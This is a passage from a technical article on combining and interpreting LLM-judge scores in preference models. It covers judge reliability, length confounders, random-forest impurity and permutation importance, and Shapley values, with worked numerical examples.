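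By contrast, *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measured self-agreement of 0.886 to 0.969 for newer models that scored one criterion per call. Some of the variation between studies comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

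High agreement across repeated runs shows only that the judge gives the same score to the same prompt. Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that repeated runs measure the randomness in a model's output but not its sensitivity to wording. A modeller has to vary the wording as well to measure that sensitivity.

Reliability also depends on the responses being scored. Zhu simulated a judge that erred on 4.72% of checklist items and computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which measures how well the items agree. At the same error rate, the coefficient rose from 0.01 when the responses were similar in quality to 0.68 when they varied. Judges' reliabilities can therefore be compared only on the same responses, and even then a judge will look unreliable if the quality it scores barely varies among them.

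Averaging k runs divides the noise variance by k but doesn't reduce errors that recur in every run. In Sunkavalli's data, more runs would shrink only the run-to-run noise (7.8% of the total variance), not the stable disagreements between models about particular essays (14.3%).

### How noise changes the weights

Suppose two judges score the same quality q, which has a variance of 1, and raters care about q and nothing else. The scores are

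s₁ = q + e₁ and s₂ = q + e₂,

where the errors are independent of q and of each other. The reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. Since r = 1/(1 + σ²_noise), the error variances are 1/0.9 − 1 = 1/9 and 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. The scores therefore have variances of 10/9 and 2, and their covariance is 1, the variance of q. Each score also has a covariance of 1 with the label.

The weights that minimise the squared error satisfy

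(10/9)w₁ + w₂ = 1
w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

The second equation gives w₁ = 1 − 2w₂. Substituting this into the first gives 10/9 − (11/9)w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 1/11 and w₁ = 9/11.

One judge gets nine times the weight of the other because its error variance is one ninth as large. Both judges measure the same quality, which the raters value only once. Permutation importance and removal importance both exaggerate the ratio to 45 to 1. If the modeller ran the noisy judge nine times and averaged the scores, its error variance would fall to 1/9 and both weights would become 9/19, even though the raters' values hadn't changed.

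Noise also shifts weight between judges of different qualities. Suppose truthfulness and logical consistency each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, and the truthfulness judge has a reliability of 0.9 and the logic judge 0.5. If a one-unit increase in either quality adds one point to raters' liking, the best weights are 1.14 for truthfulness and 0.46 for logic. If raters care only about logic, truthfulness still gets 0.25 and logic gets 0.44, because the reliable truthfulness score helps predict variation in logic that the noisy judge misses. With Gaussian scores, these linear weights give the best possible prediction, so a forest or GAM with enough data would learn nearly the same function.

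Unreliable scores can also make duplicate judges look distinct. The two judges of q correlate at only √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67, although they measure exactly the same thing. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for the unreliability, and a corrected value near 1 indicates that the two judges should be merged. It is therefore best to measure repeatability before using the correlation matrix to decide that two judges are distinct.

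### Length and other outside causes

Judges' scores can also be correlated because of a feature that no rubric mentions. Length is a likely cause, since many language models give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality. Correlating every judge's scores with the response's length, formatting, reading difficulty and the model that wrote it can reveal such a feature.

Knowing only who wrote an answer can be very informative. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, which contains answers to questions from Reddit, no judge's accuracy differed significantly from that of a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer. A judge's own output can even affect its scores. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) found that a judge gave lower faithfulness scores when it wrote a longer analysis, and corrected for this by including that length in a regression.

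Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, present a method for finding shared causes without human labels. It assumes that each score depends on the true quality of the response, on some hidden confounders such as length, and on noise. CARE starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, where an entry is zero if two judges are unrelated once all the other scores are known. Hidden causes fill this matrix with non-zero entries, but in a pattern that a few directions can describe. In the version for continuous scores, the method splits the matrix into

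Θ = S − L,

where S has few non-zero entries and holds the direct links between pairs of judges, and L has few directions and holds the hidden causes. It takes the strongest direction in L as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they load on it.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small models per task. It had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores, averaging 17.4% below plain averaging and 12.8% below majority voting. The largest reduction was 26.8%, against majority voting on UltraFeedback, where the reduction against plain averaging was about 9%. On six datasets with binary labels or preferences, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate on five, but the version described here did worse than plain averaging on three. In a set of peer reviews, one confounder that CARE found had a correlation of about 0.49 with length.

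CARE assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length were stronger, the method would treat length as quality, so Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a few human ratings when in doubt. They also designed CARE for many models that score the same thing. When judges score different qualities, the strongest shared influence is probably general goodness, and a real trade-off, such as one between depth and conciseness, could look like a confounder. For a preference model, CARE is therefore more useful for finding suspicious patterns than for replacing the fitted weights.

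The simplest correction is to add length to the preference model as an input. Suppose two judges' scores are s₁ = q₁ + ℓ and s₂ = q₂ + ℓ, where q₁, q₂ and length ℓ are independent and each have variance 1, and raters care only about length. Each judge gets a weight of 1/3 when the model leaves out length. Adding length reduces both judges' weights to 0 and gives length a weight of 1.

The weight on length can be misleading, though. If raters care only about q₁, the label equals s₁ − ℓ, so length gets a weight of −1. This weight cancels the length bias in the first judge's score and doesn't mean that raters dislike long answers.

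Length can also be a sign of real quality. Zhu built short science answers from checklists of required points, and the number of sentences correlated at 0.63 with the number of points an answer covered, since covering more points takes more sentences. Adding length to a model changes what a judge's weight means, so the weight for explanatory depth becomes the value of extra depth among answers of equal length. Fitting the model with and without length shows how much this affects each judge's importance, and if the importance changes much, it is worth reporting both figures.

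## Reading a random forest: impurity and permutation importance

A forest of several hundred trees is too large to read split by split, so a judge's weight has to come from one of the two summary figures that forest software offers. Impurity importance adds up the error reductions from splits on a judge's scores as the trees are grown. Permutation importance, described earlier, is the rise in error after shuffling one judge's scores. Impurity importance needs no extra computation. It is the default in scikit-learn, according to *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2025), so a ranking that doesn't name its measure may well use it.

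### Impurity importance, step by step

The impurity of a group of responses is the variance of their labels. The calculation has four steps:

1. At a split, take the variance of the labels in the group and subtract the variance that remains in the two new groups, averaged in proportion to their sizes.
2. Multiply this reduction by the group's share of all the responses in the tree, because a split of 1,000 responses affects the total error more than a split of ten.
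3. Add up the results for all the splits that use the same judge.
4. Average the judge's totals over all the trees.

The small tree built earlier from six responses has two splits. The six labels have a variance of 32/6 = 5.33. The split on truthfulness leaves groups of three with variances of 0.67 and 2, which average 1.33, so the reduction is 4. This split divides all six responses, so its weight is 1 and truthfulness gets an importance of 4. The split on conciseness divides D, E and F, whose labels have a variance of 2, into groups with zero variance. The reduction is 2 and the weight is 3/6, so conciseness gets an importance of 1. Many programs rescale the importances to add up to 1, which gives 0.8 for truthfulness and 0.2 for conciseness.

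Before rescaling, the two importances add up to 5, or 94% of the variance of the labels, which matches the tree's R² of 0.94 on the same six responses. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that in any tree, the unscaled importances divided by the variance of the labels add up to the R² on the training data.

Agarwal and colleagues show that the same is true of each judge separately. A tree is equivalent to a linear regression with one input per split. A judge's impurity importance, divided by the variance, is the training R² of that regression when it uses only that judge's splits. With only the truthfulness split, the small tree predicts 3 or 7 and has an R² of 24/32 = 0.75. With only the conciseness split, it starts from the mean of 5, subtracts 1 for D and F and adds 2 for E, which gives an R² of 6/32 = 0.19. Dividing the importances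 of 4 and 1 by the variance of 5.33 gives the same two numbers.

### What distorts impurity importance

Like R² computed on training data, impurity importance increases when trees fit noise. Forests usually consist of fully grown trees, in which each leaf holds a single response. Such a tree makes no errors on its training data, so its importances add up to the entire variance of the labels, including noise. If the best possible R² is 0.58, as in the earlier worked example, 42% of the total importance comes from fitting noise. Scornet therefore warns against computing impurity importance from fully grown trees.

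Some judges get more of this false credit than others. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) generated 120 observations with a yes-or-no label and five inputs unrelated to it. One input was continuous and the other four were unordered categories with 2, 4, 10 and 20 levels. A fair measure would give all five the same importance on average. Over 1,000 repetitions, impurity importance was strongly biased towards the continuous input and the inputs with many categories.

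The bias arises because the more split points the program can try, the more likely it is to find one that separates high labels from low ones by luck. An input with v ordered values has v − 1 split points, so a judge that scores from 0.0 to 4.0 to one decimal can have 40, while a judge that gives only 3.5 or 7.5 has one. Averaging a noisy judge's scores over several runs reduces the noise and also creates more distinct values, and both can raise its impurity importance. The bias is probably milder among judges than among the categories in the simulation, because 20 unordered categories can form two groups in 524,287 ways. But the simulation's continuous input had only 119 split points and still benefited.

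When two judges' scores are correlated, a split can use one in place of the other, so a judge can gain importance even if the raters ignore it. In the earlier example, raters cared about truthfulness (T) but not about logical consistency (L), and the two judges' scores correlated at 0.9. If the program chooses between two randomly selected judges out of the three at each split, T is missing from a third of the first splits. The program then picks L, which reduces the error there by 81% as much as T would.

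Scornet analyzed such competition for a label equal to X₁ + X₂ + αX₃ plus noise, where X₁ and X₂ are positively correlated and X₃ is independent of both. The first split uses X₃ only if its coefficient is more than twice as large as theirs. The total importance of X₁ and X₂ converges to the variance of X₁ + X₂, but there is no fixed limit for how it is divided between them. At a correlation of 0.94, the total is 0.323, and X₁'s share can be 0.318 in one tree and 0.005 in an equally good one. Averaging over many trees with random subsets of inputs should even out the division, which is why Scornet recommends many shallow trees.

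Simulations have given conflicting results on whether trees generally favour correlated inputs. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* contrasts two earlier studies, one finding that trees favoured correlated inputs in their early splits, and the other that forests favoured uncorrelated inputs across all splits unless the effects were large. Scornet adds that the preference reverses when the correlation is negative. So a reader can't correct a ranking by lowering the importance of every correlated judge.

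When inputs are correlated, those with no effect on the label can have the highest impurity importance. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) reports a simulation with 1,000 observations and 1,000 repetitions, in which the label was X₁ + X₂ plus noise and three other inputs had no effect. X₁ and X₂ had the highest impurity importance when all five inputs were independent and when every pair correlated at 0.8. When X₁ and X₂ correlated at 0.5 and every other pair still correlated at 0.8, all three inputs with no effect ranked above them.

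The covariances explain the reversal. All the inputs have a variance of 1, so X₁ has a covariance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 with the label, while each noise input has 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. A noise input is then the best single predictor, and a tree splits on it first whenever it is among the candidates. With all correlations at 0.8, the true inputs have a covariance of 1.8, so a tree splits on one of them first instead. A judge with a strong halo effect could act like the noise input, because its scores may correlate with truthfulness and with depth more closely than those two correlate with each other.

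Impurity importance has a clear meaning when the inputs are independent, the true function is additive and the trees stop well short of full depth. Scornet proved that under these conditions a judge's importance approaches the variance of its curve's values across the responses. For a linear function, this variance is βₖ²vₖ, half the permutation importance.

Outside that case, it is unclear what the importance estimates. Scornet shows that when the label is a product of inputs with identical roles, two equally good trees can give the same input different importances, and the input split second can get more importance than the one split first. A judge's position in a tree is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Judge scores are rarely independent, so a panel seldom meets the conditions for interpreting importances clearly.

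### Corrections to impurity importance

One group of corrections measures each split's error reduction on responses that the tree was not trained on. Each tree is trained on a random sample containing about 63% of the distinct responses, and the other 37% are its out-of-bag responses. A split that only fitted noise should not systematically reduce error on these, so the false credit largely disappears.

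Another approach adds artificial inputs that are known to be useless. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) lets the forest also split on shuffled copies of the inputs, then subtracts each copy's importance from the original's. The corrected measure no longer favours inputs with many categories and is almost as fast to compute as the standard one. However, it corrects a bias that comes from chance, so it would not remove L's credit in the example, which comes from a real correlation with the label.

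MDI+, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, builds on the regression form of a tree. It adds each judge's raw score to the inputs, so the regression can fit a linear effect directly instead of approximating it with many splits. It then fits the regression with a penalty to reduce overfitting and evaluates each judge's partial predictions on responses left out of the fit. In their simulations, MDI+ often identified the true inputs more than 10% better than its closest competitor. In two case studies on cancer data, its top-ranked genes were much more stable than those of other measures.

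Fröhlich and colleagues instead change how the trees are grown. Before evaluating a split on one judge, their method reweights the responses in the group so that this judge's scores are nearly uncorrelated with the others. A judge that predicts the label only through its correlation with another then loses most of its advantage. Stronger decorrelation makes the importances more faithful, but it also makes the forest less accurate because fewer responses have any influence. A setting controls this trade-off. In their simulations with correlated inputs, the method consistently gave better importances than a standard forest did.

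### How permutation importance works

Permutation importance requires only the finished forest and some held-out responses, not the record of splits. Averaging over repeated shuffles makes the estimate more stable.

The six-response tree can serve as an example again, although a real calculation would use new responses. Half of the conciseness scores are above the split point of 2.6, so after a shuffle each response is equally likely to have a score above or below it. The predictions for A, B and C don't change because the tree doesn't use their conciseness scores. D, E and F are each predicted to be 6 or 9, and after a shuffle each prediction is wrong half of the time. A wrong prediction adds a squared error of 9, or 4.5 on average for each of these three responses. The expected rise is therefore 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 in total, or 2.25 per response across all six.

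The same calculation for truthfulness gives 11.25 per response. Much of this comes from A, a concise but untruthful response with a label of 2. Whenever the permutation gives A a high truthfulness score, the tree predicts 9. Truthfulness is therefore five times as important as conciseness by permutation, compared with four times by impurity. The 11.25 is also more than twice the variance of the labels.

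Shuffling largely removes the false credit for noise. In the simulation by Strobl and colleagues with five useless inputs, the average permutation importance of each was close to zero. But the values varied more from run to run for inputs with many categories, most of all for the one with 20, so a single run could still badly overstate or understate their importance. Strobl and colleagues also tested a different kind of forest, cforest in the R package party, which chooses splits by statistical tests, and gave each tree a sample drawn without replacement. Permutation importance and a simple count of how often the trees split on each input were reliable only with this setup.

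### Three versions under one name

Published values for permutation importance come from at least three procedures, which Bénard and colleagues identified by reading the code of the main forest packages.

| Version | Software | Whose error | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-test | scikit-learn, randomForestSRC | The whole forest | A separate test set |
| Breiman-Cutler | randomForest, ranger, randomForestSRC | Each tree, then averaged | The tree's out-of-bag responses |
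| Ishwaran-Kogalur | randomForestSRC | The forest, using only trees that did not train on the response | Out-of-bag responses |

The randomForest package also divides the result by the standard deviation of the error differences unless the user turns this off. Bénard and colleagues consider this questionable, because an input with no influence has a standard deviation near zero and can get a high scaled importance. Strobl and colleagues advise against interpreting the size of the scaled figure, since it depends on the number of trees. The unscaled version is therefore the better one to report.

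People often use the three versions interchangeably, but Bénard and colleagues proved that they approach different quantities as the data grow. Let f be the true function from scores to expected label, and let s′ be a response's scores after judge k's score has changed places with another response's. Three quantities make up the limits:

- removal part: R = E[Var(f(s) | s₋ₖ)]
- marginal part: M = E[Var(f(s′) | s₋ₖ)]
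- shift part: D = E[(E[f(s) | s₋ₖ] − E[f(s′) | s₋ₖ])²]

The train-test and Breiman-Cutler versions approach R + M + D. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version approaches R + D.

The removal part is the removal importance from the earlier example, which is the figure to use when dropping a judge. Dividing it by the variance of the labels gives the total Sobol index, a standard measure in sensitivity analysis, which traces uncertainty in a result back to its inputs.

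The marginal part is the value the same index would have if judge k's scores were unrelated to those of the other judges. It measures how much the expected label would then vary with judge k's score. A truthfulness judge that raters' preferences depend on has a large marginal part even when a consistency judge gives nearly the same scores.

The shift part is not a useful measure of importance. Responses with low consistency usually have low truthfulness too, which lowers their expected label. Shuffling the truthfulness scores raises the expected score of these responses to the overall mean, so their typical prediction goes up. D is the mean square of these shifts. It is zero when the judge is independent of the others and grows with dependence.

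For T in the earlier example, R is 0.19, M is 1.00 and D is 0.81, and they add up to the permutation importance of 2.00. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version leaves out M and gives 1.00.

R + D equals M whenever the true function is additive, as it is here, because the shift part makes up exactly what the removal part loses through correlation. The versions then differ only by the factor of 2 described earlier, and the importance of a judge that raters ignore approaches zero however strongly that judge correlates with the others. Bénard and colleagues consider permutation importance quite suitable in this case for ranking all influential inputs, but not for choosing a small panel.

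When judges are correlated and interact, the ranking can be wrong even with unlimited data. Bénard and colleagues give an example with five inputs in which the sign of X₃ decides whether the label depends on 1.5·X₁X₂ or on X₄X₅. The correlation is 0.9 within the first pair and 0.6 within the second. Removing X₁ would reduce the explained variance by 7% of the label variance, and removing X₄ would reduce it by 10%, so X₁ is the better one to drop. In a forest fitted to 3,000 observations, however, the Breiman-Cutler version gave X₁ an importance of 0.24 and X₄ only 0.10. This is largely due to the shift part, which for X₁ exceeds the other two parts combined once the correlation within the pair passes 0.71.

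### Score combinations that no response has

These limits rest on the assumption that every combination of scores appears in the data with some frequency, which is unlikely for a panel of judges. Hardly any response scores 3.8 for truthfulness and 0.5 for logical consistency, but shuffling creates many such combinations. The forest then has to extrapolate to combinations for which it had no training data.

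Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show how trees make predictions for combinations of scores outside the training data. Each combination still falls into some leaf. If a response has high truthfulness and very low consistency, the training responses in its leaf tend to come from the edge of the data, where both scores are high or both are low. Which group they come from depends on the judge that the tree happened to split on. Some trees therefore predict a high label and others a low one, so the forest's average depends on both judges even if raters care only about truthfulness.

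In their demonstration, the label was x₁ plus a little noise, and a second input, x₂, correlated with x₁ at about 0.9 but had no effect. They fitted forests to 200 observations at a time, 100 times. The predictions depended almost entirely on x₁ where there were data, but also on x₂ in the corners without data, so shuffling x₂ raised the error and made it look important.

A larger simulation used a linear rule to generate labels for 2,000 observations with ten inputs. Five of the inputs had a coefficient of 1. When all the inputs were independent, forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then correlated two of the five at 0.9. Forests and neural networks ranked that pair above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the inputs correctly.

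More data helped only partly. In another run, the correlated pair had coefficients of 0.8 and should have ranked below the three inputs with coefficients of 1. As the sample grew, the error disappeared at low correlations, but at high correlations it only shrank and was still present with 5,000 observations, more than twice as many as Sprejer and colleagues used.

This helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting claims. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* warns that an input with no effect of its own can get a high permutation importance through its correlation with an influential one, while the theory for additive functions gives the same input zero. The theory assumes that the forest has learned the true function everywhere, even in the empty corners of the input space, which a real forest has not done.

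This problem affects a GAM much less, because shuffling a judge's scores only moves each score to another point on that judge's curve, within the range of the data, and leaves the other curves unchanged.

### Remedies and their costs

The alternatives to ordinary shuffling differ mainly in what they measure, and less in how accurately they measure it. The last two columns of the table show the values each alternative would approach for truthfulness and logical consistency in the earlier example.

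| Method | Question | Extra work | T | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | How much does the forest rely on this judge? | New predictions only | 2.00 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | How much does it rely on what this judge adds to the others? | A model of each judge's scores given the others | 0.38 | 0 |
| Leaving out and refitting | How much accuracy would the panel lose without this judge? | One new forest per judge | 0.19 | 0 |
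| Sobol-MDA | The same, as a share of the label variance | Another pass through the existing trees | 0.095 | 0 |
| Dropping correlated partners first | How much would this judge add if similar judges were absent? | Two new forests per judge | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Conditional permutation shuffles a judge's scores only among responses that have similar scores from the other judges. A truthfulness score of 3.8 then goes to another response that scored high on consistency, and the impossible combinations mostly disappear. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues developed the method in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008) to remove the advantage that ordinary shuffling gives to correlated inputs.

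The weak point of conditional permutation importance is its threshold, which determines which other inputs the procedure holds roughly constant. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat this threshold as a setting that moves the result between a judge's contribution beyond the others and its contribution when the others are ignored. Two people can therefore get different rankings from the same forest, so anyone who reports conditional importances should also report the threshold.

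*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes two forms of permutation importance designed to model the dependence between inputs directly. One is conditional, and the other uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the inputs that preserve their correlations. Both first transform the inputs towards a Gaussian distribution, which makes it easier to generate realistic replacement scores. The paper reports that both reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Judge scores with many ties may be hard to transform this way.

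Leaving a judge out and refitting needs no model of the other scores and never runs the forest on an unreal response. Hooker and Mentch also describe a variant that shuffles the judge's scores and then fits a new forest to the shuffled data, which keeps the number of inputs the same. They proved that in linear regression all these measures approach either the squared coefficient times the variance in the judge's scores that can't be predicted from the other judges' scores, or twice that product. For T that variance is 0.19, which gives the 0.19 and the 0.38 in the table.

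The choice of permutation method can change a ranking considerably on real data. Hooker and Mentch fitted a forest to hourly bicycle rentals with 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they refitted the forest after shuffling. They point out that selecting inputs by the ordinary ranking might have meant keeping temperature instead of the year, possibly harming the later analysis.

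The computing time for refitting grows with the square of the number of inputs, but ten more forests take little time to fit for a panel of ten judges and a few thousand responses. The larger worry is that a small difference between two separately fitted forests can be due to chance.

Bénard and colleagues designed Sobol-MDA to measure the effect of removing a judge without training a new forest. To ignore a judge, the program sends each response down both branches wherever a tree splits on that judge, so the response can end up in several leaves. It then finds the training responses that reach the same set of leaves and predicts their average label. The judge's importance is the resulting rise in out-of-bag error, divided by the variance of the labels.

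In the six-response tree, ignoring conciseness merges the leaves for D, E and F, whose prediction becomes 7. The squared error rises from 2 to 8, so conciseness gets 6/32 = 0.19. Ignoring truthfulness leaves only the conciseness split, with A, C and E on one side and B, D and F on the other. Both groups have a mean label of 5, so the tree predicts no better than the overall mean and truthfulness gets 30/32 = 0.94. The two scores add up to more than 1 because conciseness is useful only in combination with truthfulness, so ignoring truthfulness also removes the contribution of conciseness.

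In the example with five interacting inputs, Sobol-MDA estimated 0.05 for X₁ and 0.08 for X₄, close to the true values of 0.07 and 0.10 and in the right order. A harder simulation had 200 inputs in five groups of 40. Inputs in the same group had a correlation of 0.8, and only one input per group affected the label. With 1,000 observations, the probability that those five inputs ranked in the top five was 0.90 for Sobol-MDA, 0.33 for the Ishwaran-Kogalur version, and zero for both the Breiman-Cutler version and a refitting method. The refitting method's estimates are noisy because it splits the data several times. When Bénard and colleagues used the measures to discard inputs one by one from real datasets, Sobol-MDA usually produced more accurate forests with few inputs, but it gave no significant gain on a prostate dataset.

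A panel of ten judges has far fewer inputs than the 200-input setting, so the advantage over plain refitting should be smaller. When two good judges duplicate each other, Hooker and Mentch advise removing or shuffling them together and refitting.

A correction from June 2026 takes the opposite approach and raises the importance scores of judges with close substitutes. In *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that correlated inputs make one another look less important than they are. For each input, their method deletes the other inputs that correlate with it among observations with the same label. It then fits one forest with the input and one without it, and reports the difference in accuracy. A second version sorts all the inputs into clusters and deletes the others in the input's cluster instead.

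Their main example classifies wheat seeds from seven measurements. Compactness is calculated from area and perimeter, so an ordinary forest that has both of those gives compactness an importance near zero. The correction gives compactness a small positive importance and substantially raises the importance of area, perimeter and the length of the kernel's groove. The two versions differ on groove length, whose importance the clustering version barely changes because it puts groove length in a different cluster from area and perimeter.

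Zhou and colleagues concede that the method slightly overestimates importance, because the deleted inputs also carry their own information, but they expect the excess to be negligible if the remaining inputs predict well. The excess is large in the earlier example, where L can replace most of the information lost by deleting T and so gets 0.81 although raters ignore it. Grouping inputs by their correlation at a fixed label can also link unrelated judges. T and harmlessness are independent in the example, but they correlate at −0.29 among responses with the same label, because a response that is weaker on one must be stronger on the other to get that label.

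The evidence for the correction comes from real datasets in which nobody knows the true importances. Zhou and colleagues assess the results mostly by whether they agree with expert knowledge, such as the medical significance of a blood test. But an input can be medically important and still not help predict a particular label. For a panel of judges, the corrected figure is useful for finding a substitute when a judge becomes too expensive or unavailable, but it can't show which of two similar judges measures the quality that raters care about.

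## Reading a random forest: Shapley values

In the example with truthfulness (T), logical consistency (L) and harmlessness (H), either T or L can predict 0.81 of the variance in the labels. Removal importance gives neither judge credit for that shared part, the correction by Zhou and colleagues gives both full credit, and Shapley values divide the credit between them. Shapley values are also calculated for each response first, so a reader can see which scores led the forest to predict 9 for one answer and 3 for another, then combine the results into a ranking.

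### Dividing one prediction among the judges

The method comes from game theory, where Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, the version for predictive models, treats the judges as the team. The winnings are the gap between the prediction for one response and the average prediction. To divide the gap, bring in the judges' scores one at a time, note how much each score changes the prediction, and average these changes over every possible order. As a formula, judge k's value is

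φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] · [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of other judges, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the average prediction when only the scores from the judges in S are known, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly those judges come before k.

The six-response tree predicts 9 for response E, which scores 3.5 on truthfulness and 3.2 on conciseness. When we treat one of E's scores as unknown, we replace it with the corresponding score from each of the six responses in turn and average the tree's predictions.

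| Known scores for E | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 7.5 |
| Conciseness | 6 |
| Both | 9 |

If truthfulness comes first, it adds 2.5 and conciseness then adds 1.5. If conciseness comes first, it adds 1 and truthfulness then adds 3. The averages are 2.75 for truthfulness and 1.25 for conciseness, which add up to 4, the difference between 9 and 5.

To rank judges globally, most people take each judge's mean absolute Shapley value over many responses. Over the six responses, this gives 2.25 for truthfulness and 0.75 for conciseness. Truthfulness is three times as important by this measure, compared with four times by impurity and five times by permutation. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so it measures how far each judge moves the predictions, whether or not they become more accurate. If the forest has fitted noise, its Shapley values will partly reflect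 that noise.

Response A gets +0.5 for conciseness, even though it is untruthful and the tree doesn't use conciseness for untruthful responses. This happens because, when conciseness comes first in the ordering, A's truthfulness is still unknown, and the average includes truthful responses for which conciseness matters. In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove a similar result for a model that uses one of two pairs of inputs, depending on the sign of a fifth input. The pair that the model doesn't use for an observation can still get non-zero values. They conclude that Shapley values are not truly local explanations.

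Interactions cause another difficulty, because Shapley values split them equally among the inputs involved. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024), the average prediction is 5. It becomes 10 when only the first input is known, 3 when only the second is known, and 12 when both are. Knowing the second input lowers the prediction by 2 if the first is unknown and raises it by 2 if the first is known, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the separate effects and the interaction, which here are +5, −2 and +4.

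### What "absent" means

The table for E used the interventional version of Shapley values, which fills in an unknown score by drawing it from all the responses, whatever E's other scores were. The observational version averages only over responses that resemble E on the known scores, so if a response has high truthfulness, the consistency score filled in for it is probably high too.

In the T, L and H example, the best prediction is T + 2H, with every score measured from its average. Under the interventional version, knowing L never changes the prediction, so L gets zero, while T and H get their own terms, T and 2H. Under the observational version, knowing only L gives a prediction of 0.9L, because L is informative about T. Once T is known, L adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders of adding L and T gives 0.45L to L and leaves T − 0.45L for T. If a response is one point above average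 on both T and L, the interventional version gives the full point to T, while the observational version gives 0.55 to T and 0.45 to L.

The same averaging can divide the explained variance instead of a single prediction. Bénard and colleagues call the results Shapley effects and consider them well suited to ranking all influential inputs. Here v(S) is the variance that the judges in S can explain:

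- T explains 1.00 if it comes before L and adds 0.19 if it comes after, so its share is (1.00 + 0.19)/2 = 0.595.
- L explains 0.81 if it comes before T and adds nothing if it comes after, so its share is (0.81 + 0)/2 = 0.405.
- H is independent of both and adds 0.16 in every order.

The shares add up to 1.16, the total variance the model explains. Dividing each share by the label variance of 2.00 gives 0.30, 0.20 and 0.08, which add up to the R² of 0.58.

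| Judge | Mean absolute value, interventional | Mean absolute value, observational | Share of explained variance, observational |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.595 |
| L | 0 | 0.36 | 0.405 |
| H | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

L, which the raters ignore, comes last in the interventional ranking and ahead of H in the observational one.

The interventional version has the advantage of describing the function, so a judge that the function doesn't use gets zero, however strongly its scores correlate with the others. Liu and colleagues prefer this version and cite a causal argument for it by Janzing and co-authors. Like permutation importance, it has the weakness of running the forest on combinations of scores that no response has. Liu and colleagues accept this when the aim is to understand the model, since the model's behaviour outside the data can be of interest. They warn that conclusions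 about the process behind the labels require either independent inputs or assumptions that rule out extrapolation errors.

The case for the observational version is that it describes the information in the scores. Someone who sees only a high consistency score should expect a high rating, and 0.9L is the correct size of that expectation. It also stays close to score combinations that occur. Liu and colleagues cite Chen and co-authors for the view that it can make sense when the goal is to understand the relationship between inputs and labels rather than the model.

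However, observational shares depend on which other judges are on the panel. Adding an exact copy of L lowers T's share from 0.595 to 0.46 and gives L and its copy 0.27 each, or 0.54 together. Consistency now appears to matter more than truthfulness, although neither the raters nor the predictions have changed. Neither the observational nor the interventional shares are enough to show what raters value. L's interventional share of zero is right only if the fitted function matches the raters' true rule, and its observational share would still be 0.405 if the raters followed a different rule that did value consistency but gave the same predictions.

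### How TreeSHAP computes the values

Ten judges form 1,024 possible sets, and a direct calculation needs an average prediction for each. TreeSHAP is a faster algorithm for trees. At each split, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes, the program checks whether the judge's score is known. If it is, the program follows the branch that the response would take. If not, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the proportion of training data that went down that branch (*Fast TreeSHAP*, 2021). The algorithm keeps track of all the sets in one pass through the tree, so the computing time grows with the square of the tree's depth rather than exponentially with the number of judges. A forest's Shapley values are the averages of its trees' values.

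This is the path-dependent version, and it has a flaw when inputs are correlated. The proportions at a split come only from responses that passed the splits above it, so they reflect what is known higher up in the tree but not lower down. The six-response tree splits on truthfulness first. When only E's truthfulness is known, the program averages over the truthful responses, D, E and F, and gets 7. When only E's conciseness is known, it weights the top two branches equally, although two of the three concise responses are untruthful, and gets 6. A consistently observational calculation would average over responses on the same side of the known split, giving 7 in the first case and 5 in the second.

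| Version | Only truthfulness known | Only conciseness known | Value of truthfulness | Value of conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 7.5 | 6 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Observational | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Path-dependent | 7 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The path-dependent calculation combines one average from each of the other two versions, and its result matches neither. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) calls this averaging step the algorithm's main shortcoming, because its designers had presented the result as the true conditional expectation. Papers still often class the method as observational, including *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020).

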